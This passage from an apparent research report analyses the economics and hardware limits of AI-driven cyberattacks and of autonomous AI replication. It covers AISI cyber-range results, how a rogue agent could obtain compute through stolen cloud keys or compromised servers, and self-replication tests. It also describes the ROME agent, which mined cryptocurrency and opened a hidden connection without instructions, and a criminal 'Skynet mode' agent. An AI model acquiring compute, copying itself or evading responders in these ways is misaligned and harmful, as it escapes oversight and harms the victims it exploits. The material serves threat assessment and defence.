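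Irregular has proposed judging attacks by their expected cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10, roughly AISI's average for its narrow tasks at the 50-million-token limit, a 2% success rate means $500 per success. Unlike the success rate alone, this figure can be compared with what the target is worth to the attacker. A model that succeeds half the time at $200 an attempt costs $400 per success, while one that succeeds 2% of the time at $1 an attempt costs $50. The weaker model would be the better choice for an attacker who can tolerate frequent failures.

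AISI and Irregular found that, on hard tasks, cost per success falls and then rises as the token budget grows. Too small a budget ends almost every attempt before it can succeed, while too large a budget lets the agent keep spending after it has made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it cannot solve. The log-linear rule also implies a minimum cost per success, reached when the success rate equals *b* ÷ ln 2. With the figures in the table, that minimum is about $160, at 13.6 million tokens and a success rate of only about 7%. An attacker trying to minimize cost per success would therefore stop each attempt early and start another, even though longer attempts succeed more often.

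On the full range, at $85 a run, a model that finishes one attempt in ten costs $850 per completed attack. The cost falls to $283 if it finishes three in ten and to $142 if it finishes six in ten. These figures are illustrative, because prices differ widely between models. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so 71 DeepSeek runs cost about as much as one with Opus 4.6. But on The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far on average as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the leaders, and cost per completed attack can't be calculated for a model that never finishes. The low price matters more on tasks the model can solve. On tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Opus cost $12.50.

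### When retries stop working

The 87% figure is too high if copies of a model tend to fail against the same networks. Suppose a model succeeds 4% of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen network give only about a 49% chance of success. After 100 failures, the network is almost certainly one the model can't break into, and another 100 attempts would add very little.

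This is a serious problem for an attacker who wants one particular company, but much less so for an attacker who will accept any victim, because 100 attempts on 100 different companies still produce two successes on average. Retries therefore favour opportunistic attacks, in which the attacker can leave a difficult network and try another.

Failed attempts can also alert the defender. Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that each failure has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that leads the responders to shut the attacker out for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before this happens is:

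0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29%

Further attempts cannot raise this figure, because the attacker will probably be locked out first. If only 1% of failures cause a lockout, the limit rises to 67%. Once detection works, the attacker gains more from quieter or more skilful attempts than from additional ones. However, an alert that nobody acts on does not lock the attacker out, so at night or during a larger incident the real lockout rate could be far below the security software's apparent rate.

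An agent can carry out much of an attack without the victim seeing anything. It can download a copy of the software the target uses, search it for flaws and test its attack code thousands of times on its own machine. It doesn't need to touch the real network until it has something that works. Extra tokens should help most with this kind of work, because the agent can check its own results.

### A better model or a larger budget

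With the same token budget, progress rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 over 18 months, a gain that came from the models themselves. Giving Opus 4.6 ten times as many tokens raised its progress further, to 16 steps.

At 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview averaged 6 more steps than Opus 4.6. About two months of model development added as many steps as a tenfold increase in budget. If Opus 4.6 kept improving at the same rate with each doubling of the budget, it would need about a billion tokens, or $850 per run, to match Mythos Preview's average. To average all 32 steps, it would need nearly 400 times the tested budget, or about $32,000 per run. An extrapolation that long is unreliable because some steps may be too hard for the older model at any budget. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

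Better models also make better use of extra tokens. AISI says that before November 2025, many models soon stopped benefiting from more tokens because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI has since measured the longest tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, based on how long the tasks take an expert. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for models at the current frontier. The proportional gains are similar, but the frontier models gained far more hours. AISI also found that the trend in task length over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

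More tokens make no difference once a task is easy for a model. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more of expert work, on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the last one every time when AISI removed the limit. A larger token budget helps most on tasks just beyond what a model can do with a small one. Each new model changes which tasks those are, though newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

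Responders' estimates of what an attacker can do with a given stock of chips therefore soon go out of date. An attacker who replaces Opus 4.6 with a model like Mythos Preview gets the benefit of ten times the tokens without needing more chips, although each token may take more compute to produce.

### A harder network, still without defenders

The Last Ones contains an attack path planted by its designers. AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted path, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate account directories for its corporate, management and research systems. The agent starts without a login and has to recover the research administrator's scrambled password.

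OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs in November 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which is still far above any result on The Last Ones in April.

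GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model cut the typical cost by about 60% on a task that both could do reliably. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had earlier described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more token-efficient than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so the cost of success can vary more than threefold even for one model on one network.

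Three conditions in the test helped the models. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public versions, and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords was not running. In July, AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes in such tests may come more from flaws in the test than from skill at attacking networks. However, AISI regards the scores as a minimum, and a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them.

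The biggest omission from these tests is people trying to stop the attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine, but no security team or AI responders. In April and May AISI said that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but by the beginning of December 2026 it had published no results with active defenders. Other researchers have tested attacking agents against AI defenders on simulated networks, but those experiments do not show how much a larger token budget helps an attacker against a human team with conventional tools.

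The closest evidence comes from Irregular's tests of evasion, which is a separate skill from breaking in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85%. Irregular recorded no successful attack on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra was hardly any better at evasion, scoring 52% compared with 51%. If this pattern holds, detection will limit retries even as each attempt becomes more capable.

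Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, but detection helps only if the defenders react in time.

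## What consumer and local hardware can run

The models in the cyber tests ran on data-centre chips. An agent that lost access to a data centre would have to use the machines in homes and offices. These have less memory, read it more slowly, run on household electricity and exchange data over slow connections.

### What fits on a card, a laptop and a small server

The table gives approximate figures for four local machines. The 96 GB cards are Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card.

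| Machine | Fast memory | Rated bandwidth | Maximum power | A model that fits at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W | Qwen3-32B, 16 GB |
| Laptop with Apple's M5 Max chip | 128 GB | 0.6 TB/s | 140 W | gpt-oss-120b, 60 GB |
| Workstation with two 96 GB cards | 192 GB | 3.6 TB/s | 1,200 W for the cards | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 142 GB |
| Small server with eight 96 GB cards | 768 GB | 14 TB/s | 4,800 W for the cards | Kimi K2.6, 500 GB |

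A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 16 GB by the memory formula, so it fits on the gaming card. Real files are somewhat larger because they keep some parameters at higher precision. For example, a common 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B takes 19.9 GB. Kimi K2.6 would need at least 16 gaming cards just to hold its weights.

The KV cache takes up much of the remaining space. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache at a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for supporting software, which limits an RTX 5090 to models of about 40 billion parameters. At 20,000 tokens the cache grows to about 16 GB, which lowers the limit to roughly 25 billion. Some models need a much smaller cache. Qwen3-32B stores 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 numbers per token, or 0.13 MB at one byte each. A 25,000-token context therefore takes 3.3 GB, and three such contexts fit beside a 20 GB file.

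Bandwidth then determines the speed. *The LLM Time Machine* (jhammant) tested the best local models of two dates on a 128 GB M5 Max laptop. The September 2024 model, with 72 billion parameters, generated 8 tokens per second, and the April 2026 model, with 27 billion, generated 22. Speed rose by about the same factor as size fell, as the bandwidth formula predicts. In both cases the laptop read about 350 GB of weights per second, a little over half its rated bandwidth.

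If an RTX 5090 also reaches half its rating, three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model with 25,000-token contexts would generate about 30 tokens per second each, or 90 in total. At the earlier range of 12,000 to 125,000 tokens per human hour, one gaming card running day and night would produce as much text as 8 to 80 people working eight-hour shifts. The main handicap of an agent on home hardware is therefore its less capable model rather than the amount of text it can produce.

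In many laptops and small workstations, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool of memory. msuiche argues in *Local Models Within Reach* that this design suits AI models because data doesn't have to cross a slower link between the two processors. Mixture-of-experts models also help because they read only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, reads 13 billion of its 284 billion. At 4 bits per parameter, it is too large for a laptop with 128 GB of memory, but a 3-bit version would take up about 107 GB. According to Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the score of the best model that a laptop could run doubled every 10.7 months in the two years to May 2026, while the hardware barely changed.

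Electricity is a smaller obstacle for one card than for a server. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, while a standard American wall socket supplies at most 1.8. An RTX 5090 at full load uses about 14 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly half of what an average American home consumes, so the owner of a hijacked card might notice the heat, the fan noise or the bill. In a study that dshr (2026) quotes, local models' accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025.

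Connection speeds vary the most. Graphics cards in one workstation exchange about 64 GB per second, a seventh of the rate inside an H100 server. A home internet connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second sends 0.0025 GB per second.

### How far a gaming card trails the frontier

Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on one top gaming GPU, which then cost under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It limited model size to what a card could hold at 4 bits per parameter, which was 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then fitted one trend line to the scores of the highest-scoring open-weight models below those limits and another to those of frontier models, and measured the average time between the lines.

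The lag varied by test. It was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. It was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite that includes both tests. On LM Arena, where users ask their own questions and vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months, although small models were improving faster there than frontier models.

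Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The LM Arena result fits that warning, since a developer can't prepare for users' questions as closely as for a fixed test. All four measures also mainly test how well a model answers questions, whereas an intrusion requires an agent to maintain a plan over hundreds of commands.

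Epoch AI's comparison ends with GPT-5 in August 2025, but its data on newer models allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, came out in February 2026 and scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's capability index, with an uncertainty range of 141 to 151. The frontier had reached about that level 11 months earlier with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 144.6. The gap on MMLU-Pro is similar. The 27-billion-parameter model on jhammant's laptop scored 86% in April 2026, 13 months after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that score. However, leading models were already clustered at 85% to 87% in 2025, so MMLU-Pro can no longer measure the gap precisely.

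Developers keep releasing models of this size. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists three added in one week of August: Qwen3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B. However, developers may keep their best models closed. Alibaba, for example, published the weights of its mid-range Qwen3.6 models but kept the flagship, Qwen3.6-Max, behind a paid interface (Classmethod, 2026).

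In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a single RTX 5090 to run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of today's largest open models, in roughly 18 months, or around the end of 2027. Zhou and Freeman's date for small models is a year earlier, but it applies only to self-copying in a simplified setting, while Osman's forecast covers general ability.

### How far open-weight models of any size trail

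An attacker with a server or a rented data-centre machine can run much larger open-weight models than a gaming card can hold. The best of these trail the best closed models by four to ten months, depending on the estimate.

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule is generous, because the open model counts as caught up if it wins in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag rises to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, and Epoch AI says the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals about seven months of progress.

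Whether developers can see the test in advance makes a larger difference. In an independent analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models matched closed models' earlier scores after four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or adjust a model until it does well on them. Poor hosting may exaggerate the lag on private benchmarks, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often use third-party services that sometimes run open models badly.

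The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on chips it rented. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months using its own set of benchmarks, which included non-public tests. There is a similar gap between the reported and independent results for GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it scored 42% on CAISI's private software test, where the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

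Open-weight models are closer to the frontier on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, a lag of four months. On the simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but that its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

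| Estimate | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Composite of many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Independent analysis, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subject areas, some tests private | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
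| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |

The private-benchmark figure is probably the better guide for long, unfamiliar work. Direct evidence supports a lag of four to seven months for finding and exploiting a flaw in a single target. Closed developers hold back some of their strongest models, which Epoch AI's index leaves out, so the lag behind the best existing model may be greater than any of these figures.

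### What a lag means while the frontier moves

A lag gives the age of the closed models that today's open models can match. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Kimi K3, released in July, had closed only part of that gap. On The Last Ones, it averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The difference was clearer when the models had to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest models were able to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. A model a few months behind may therefore be able to crash a program but not take control of the machine.

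How much protection the lag gives depends on whether the target changes. A hospital server that nobody patches stays equally easy to attack, and sooner or later a local model will be good enough to break into it. A company that uses frontier models to find and fix its own flaws keeps raising the skill an attacker needs. If it fixes them faster than open models improve, an attacker who relies on local models may never catch up.

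### Many home machines running one large model

Home computers could in principle share a model that none of them can hold alone. Suppose 20 gaming cards in 20 homes each store a twentieth of Kimi K2.6's layers, about 25 GB per card. Every token has to pass through all 20 cards in order, and a copy of the model cannot start its next token until the last card has finished.

Each transfer between homes carries only about 14 KB per token but takes 36 milliseconds, 30 for travel and 6 to send the data at 20 megabits per second. The 20 transfers needed for each token take 0.72 seconds, so the copy would write 1.4 tokens per second, a hundredth of what a single copy gets on a server with eight H100s. A 100,000-token chain of reasoning would take about 20 hours instead of 12 minutes. The estimate is realistic, since Petals, a system released in 2022 for sharing models among volunteers, ran a 176-billion-parameter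 model on consumer cards at about one token per second.

Each card can work on other copies while it waits, which raises total output until upload speed limits it. At 20 megabits per second, a home can pass on about 170 tokens per second, so the whole group can't generate text faster than that. The server generates 1,280 tokens per second. Splitting every layer across the homes instead would require the machines to exchange results about twice in each of Kimi's 61 layers. At 30 milliseconds per exchange, each token would take 3.7 seconds.

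Real home hardware is also uneven. Many gaming cards have only 8 GB of memory and might hold 6 GB of weights, so a chain of them would need 84 machines and take about 3 seconds per token. One slow connection delays every copy that passes through it.

Owners also switch their computers off. If each machine has a 5% chance of going offline in a given hour, the chance that all 20 stay online is 36% (0.95²⁰), and for 84 machines it is about 1%. When a machine goes offline, its part of every copy's cache is lost, and the group has to recompute that part before it can continue. Keeping two machines for each position gives the 20-part chain a 95% chance of having at least one machine online in every position, but it doubles the hardware and requires both machines to keep their caches up to date.

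Someone controlling a thousand powerful gaming cards would usually do better to run a separate small model on each. Together, the models could generate about 90,000 tokens per second, more than half the estimate for a thousand H100s running Kimi K2.6. The copies could attack a thousand weakly protected targets at once, but on a difficult network each would still be only as capable as a small model.

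### A remote model or a model on the victim's machine

An attacker can run a capable model in a data centre and put only a small program, called an implant, on the victim's machine to carry out commands and return the results. A copy of the model writing 13 tokens per second produces about 50 bytes of text per second, so the commands themselves add almost nothing to normal network traffic.

The difference in file size is enormous. The last column assumes a download speed of 100 megabits per second.

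| File | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges | 0.5 MB | 0.04 seconds |
| WannaCry's installer, from the 2017 ransomware attack | 3.6 MB | 0.3 seconds |
| Llama 2 7B at 4 bits | 3.8 GB | 5 minutes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 4 bits | 19.9 GB | 27 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits | 812 GB | 18 hours |

Implants controlled by a remote model depend on a connection to it. If responders block an implant's connection, it can only follow instructions it already has. If a cloud provider shuts down the server, every implant loses its source of new instructions. The attacker can reduce this dependence by having the large model write code in advance for situations the implants may encounter. This code takes up a few megabytes at most, but it won't cover every situation.

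A model on the victim's machine can keep making decisions after responders disconnect it from the internet. It could also search stolen files locally and send out only the valuable ones. The prototype virus described earlier already runs its model on infected machines. But such a model gives defenders more to find: several gigabytes of new files, unusual use of the graphics processor, and slower programs. If local AI software becomes common on office computers, these signs will be harder to tell from normal use. Many industrial controllers and household devices couldn't run even a small model.

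For now, a remote model is the better choice for a difficult intrusion, but it depends on a connection that responders can cut. A local model suits an attacker who needs the agent to survive disconnection and can accept less skill. An agent could also use both, with a strong remote model directing the attack and small local models taking over wherever the connection fails.

### What the limits mean for attackers and small defenders

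Local hardware is already good enough for short tasks. In the study that dshr quotes, local models successfully answered 88.7% of a million real single-reply chat and reasoning queries. Writing a convincing phishing email is about as short a task. Small models also completed many of the individual steps in the self-copying tests that Zhou and Freeman describe.

Most local hardware still can't run a model capable of completing a long intrusion. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far too large for a gaming card, fell well short of finishing The Last Ones, and a model that fits on one card would probably stop sooner. Better software could narrow the gap. In one series of experiments, small models with purpose-built attack tools outperformed larger models without them on networks of several machines. With such tools, a skilled person could get more from a gaming card than the benchmark scores suggest,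 and an agent might too if it could obtain or write them.

The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. The model's built-in refusals also offer little protection. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the ten exploit-writing tasks in one of CAISI's tests, and anyone running it on their own hardware can remove the refusals it does have.

Small organisations are the most exposed, because weaker models can attack the kind of network they have. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from Kimi K3's one complete run that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Kimi K3 is a data-centre model, but if the lag of roughly a year for gaming cards also applies to this kind of work, a model with the same ability could run on a single card during 2027. The longer lag on private tests is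 a reason to expect this later.

A small company, clinic or local utility faces the same hardware limits if it wants to keep its security data on site. An RTX 5090 can hold the same models for a defender as for an attacker, but the defender has more data to process, because an attacker's agent can ignore most of the network once it has found one way in. Based on its arithmetic rating, the card could process about 1,300 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model, or around 450 MB of text a day. A company with a few hundred employees can produce several gigabytes of logs a day, so it would need conventional software to select which entries the model processes.

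Defenders can pay for access to closed frontier models, whereas an agent cut off from its developer would have to steal it. A small organisation can send suspicious log entries to a model that is months ahead of anything its own GPU can run, if it is willing to share the data and has someone available to act on the answer.

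## How an autonomous system can obtain compute and how it can lose it

An agent that can no longer use its developer's servers needs other hardware. It can rent or buy chips, steal someone else's access to them, or break into machines that have them. The table compares these sources with the developer's own hardware.

| Source | Scale | Who pays | People the agent needs | Who might notice | How it ends |
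|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own hardware | Up to tens of thousands of chips | The developer | None | The developer | One company stops the job |
| Rented cloud | A few chips to hundreds | The renter, by the hour | Usually someone with a verifiable identity | The cloud provider, from usage and billing | The provider suspends the account |
| Stolen accounts | Up to the victim's spending limit | The victim | None | The victim, from the bill, or the provider | Either one cancels the stolen key |
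| Purchased chips | Tens to hundreds | The buyer, in advance | Sellers, installers and a landlord | Any of those people, or the electricity company | Police find and seize the machines |
| Compromised devices | Many machines, mostly weak | The owners | None | The owners, few of whom check | Someone cleans or disconnects each machine |

In general, the better the hardware, the easier it is to take away. Purchased chips are an exception, because they are fast and no provider can cut off access to them. But an agent can't unpack a server or wire a room for 10 kilowatts, and the people who do this for it could report it, blackmail it or keep the chips.

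Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors meant for its own training and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, without instructions to do either. The researchers attributed this to a side effect of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. They learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall, a conventional security tool, flagged a burst of violations. But mining produces recognisable network traffic, while extra copies of a model on servers that already run AI would look more like normal work.

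Renting compute takes money and an identity. If an H100 costs $3 an hour, a server with eight of them costs $576 a day. Such a server can run 100 copies of an AI system, so each copy could cover its share by earning $6 a day. Opening an account is harder, because banks and large cloud providers deal with people and registered companies, and an AI system is neither. But it can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, and people have given money to one before. The investor Marc Andreessen donated $50,000 to Truth Terminal, a performance-art chatbot, which is enough to rent the eight-chip server for about 87 days.

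If an autonomous system uses a stolen account, the account's owner has already passed the identity check and receives the bill. The cloud security company Sysdig has modelled a worst case in which the owner is charged $46,000 a day, about what 640 H100s would cost at the same assumed price.

How long a thief can use a stolen cloud key depends on the owner as well as the provider. In June 2024, the security company Permiso published one of its own Amazon cloud keys to see what would happen. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes and that Amazon warned Permiso the same day. But Amazon did not quarantine the key until 1 August, more than five weeks later. The heaviest use, 75,000 prompts in two days, came about 40 days after the leak. Permiso had left the key active on purpose, and an owner who acted on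 the warning could have ended the theft on the first day.

### What tests show about obtaining hardware

In 2025, UK AISI's *RepliBench* divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access to the compute. Seven leading models of the time attempted 20 families of tasks, mostly with simulated versions of outside services. In 15 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of families fell to 9. A better than even chance in ten attempts is a lenient standard, since a model that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts would meet it.

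The models were good at using compute providers' websites, choosing machines of the right size and making cryptocurrency payments. They failed completely at a simple identity check that asked for a selfie and a matching identity document, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. UK AISI expected later models to do better on the identity check because image generators had improved since the test. The failure is therefore weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

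An agent that breaks into a machine doesn't need to pass an identity check. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this route for Palisade Research. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application, extract login details and install a model, its harness and its instructions on the machine so that the copy could attack the next target. The rise from 6% to 81% described earlier comes from these tests. Closed models such as Opus 4.6 can't reach their own weights, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen instead. The 81% therefore covers breaking in and installing a model, but not the harder step of stealing a developer's weights.

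Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single A100, an older data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.4. The Qwen model would fit on a gaming card if compressed to 4 bits per weight. In one run, an agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Crossing a border was no harder for the agent than reaching another machine in the same region, but investigators would have needed help from four countries.

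The target machines had weak defences, and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find poorly protected machines with powerful graphics processors by itself. It would also have to keep control of them, which was one of the things agents did poorly in RepliBench.

### An attack agent that runs on other people's models

Criminals have already built an agent that depends on other people's AI hardware. The security company Symantec described it on 21 October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026). Symantec's researchers had caught the agent that summer with a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The operators' program sent the decoy its complete set of instructions, which were meant for a real model.

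The instructions came with about 74 tools for scanning the internet, exploiting common web software, stealing databases and passwords, and controlling hijacked machines. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that the operators had a "Skynet" mode, in which the model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, infecting new targets and installing cryptocurrency miners on them.

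In this design, the operators supply the instructions, a stranger's server runs the model, and other victims' machines do the mining. The operators pay for none of the model's compute, and no AI company can ban them because they don't use an account of their own. The agent also searches for more stolen keys and unprotected models, which would let it replace any it loses. Symantec called this a design "meant to sustain itself", according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*.

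Symantec's decoy captured instructions but did not run the tools, so it did not record a successful attack. TechRadar notes that the company gave no number of victims. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека* adds that the researchers had no evidence of the agent's use in large real attacks. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans or attempts to use stolen keys. They indicate how many people are looking for free AI compute, but are weak evidence of how far this agent spread. People built the agent and stood to collect the money, so this is not a case of an AI system escaping its owners.

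Zenity and Amazon have also recorded similar activity. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who connected an autonomous agent to a hijacked AI server, aimed it at a live French shopping site and told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that, between 3 October and mid-November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers recorded AI agents stealing keys to AI services, testing them and saving the ones that worked. Amazon could not verify all the successes listed in the agents' records.

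The supply of unprotected servers is large but limited. The security firm SentinelLabs and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for using models on local hardware. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that nearly half could carry out automated actions as well as generate text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default, but an owner can remove a server from this pool by restricting access to it. The count also includes servers with small models, many of which would be useless for a difficult intrusion.

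### Growth, removal and the hardware limit

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how fast it gains hardware and how fast responders take it away:

copies next month = copies this month × (1 + gain rate − removal rate)

Suppose every 100 copies add 50 more each month and responders remove 30. The population then grows by 20% a month, or about ninefold in a year (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9). If responders remove 60 instead, it shrinks by 10% a month, and about 28% is left after a year (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). The table starts with 1,000 copies and ignores the hardware limit.

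| Monthly gain | Monthly removal | Copies after 3 months | Copies after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3,375 | 130,000 |
| 50% | 30% | 1,728 | 8,900 |
| 50% | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 729 | 282 |
| 100% | 60% | 2,744 | 57,000 |

These rates are illustrative, because nobody has had a real population to measure. The last row shows how a better model could defeat a response that used to work. Removing 60% a month shrinks the population when copies gain 50%, but not when they gain 100%.

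If responders do nothing for three months, the population grows to 3.4 times its original size. Removing 60% a month from then on would take nearly another year to bring it back to where it started.

Early removal also slows growth more than the monthly percentages imply, because a copy that responders remove soon after launch has no time to make others. The formula includes no removals of new copies until the following month. If responders remove 30% of the new copies as well as 30% of the old ones, growth falls from 20% a month to 5% (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05), and the population less than doubles in a year.

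Palisade's public simulator models an extreme case, applying the success rates and copying times from the laboratory to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. To stop that growth, responders would have to remove each copy within about 76 minutes of its launch, on average. The Decoder reports that Palisade regards the result as an upper limit, because hardened defences would stop most real attempts.

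Growth slows before copies occupy every suitable machine. Suppose that only 87,500 machines are suitable, about half the exposed Ollama servers, and that new ones get harder to find as copies occupy more of them. If the population initially gains 50% while removal stays at 30%, growth stops when copies occupy 40% of the machines, or 35,000, because the gain has fallen to 30% by then. Responders can therefore reduce the population by securing empty machines as well as by cleaning occupied ones. Cleaning a machine without fixing the flaw does little, since an agent can break in again, and the operators of the Symantec agent had told it to reinfect the same systems repeatedly.

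### The forecast of 100,000 copies

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative version of Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues' 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecast about 100,000 rogue AI instances by November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. In this scenario, a model that can copy itself across the cloud appears in early 2026, and the first wave of rogue copies begins about six months later, after someone openly releases a sufficiently capable model. People launch most of the copies deliberately, often with starting money, and 70% of the copies only try to earn more money. Governments shut down the most harmful copies first, but the total keeps rising because hardware is not yet scarce.

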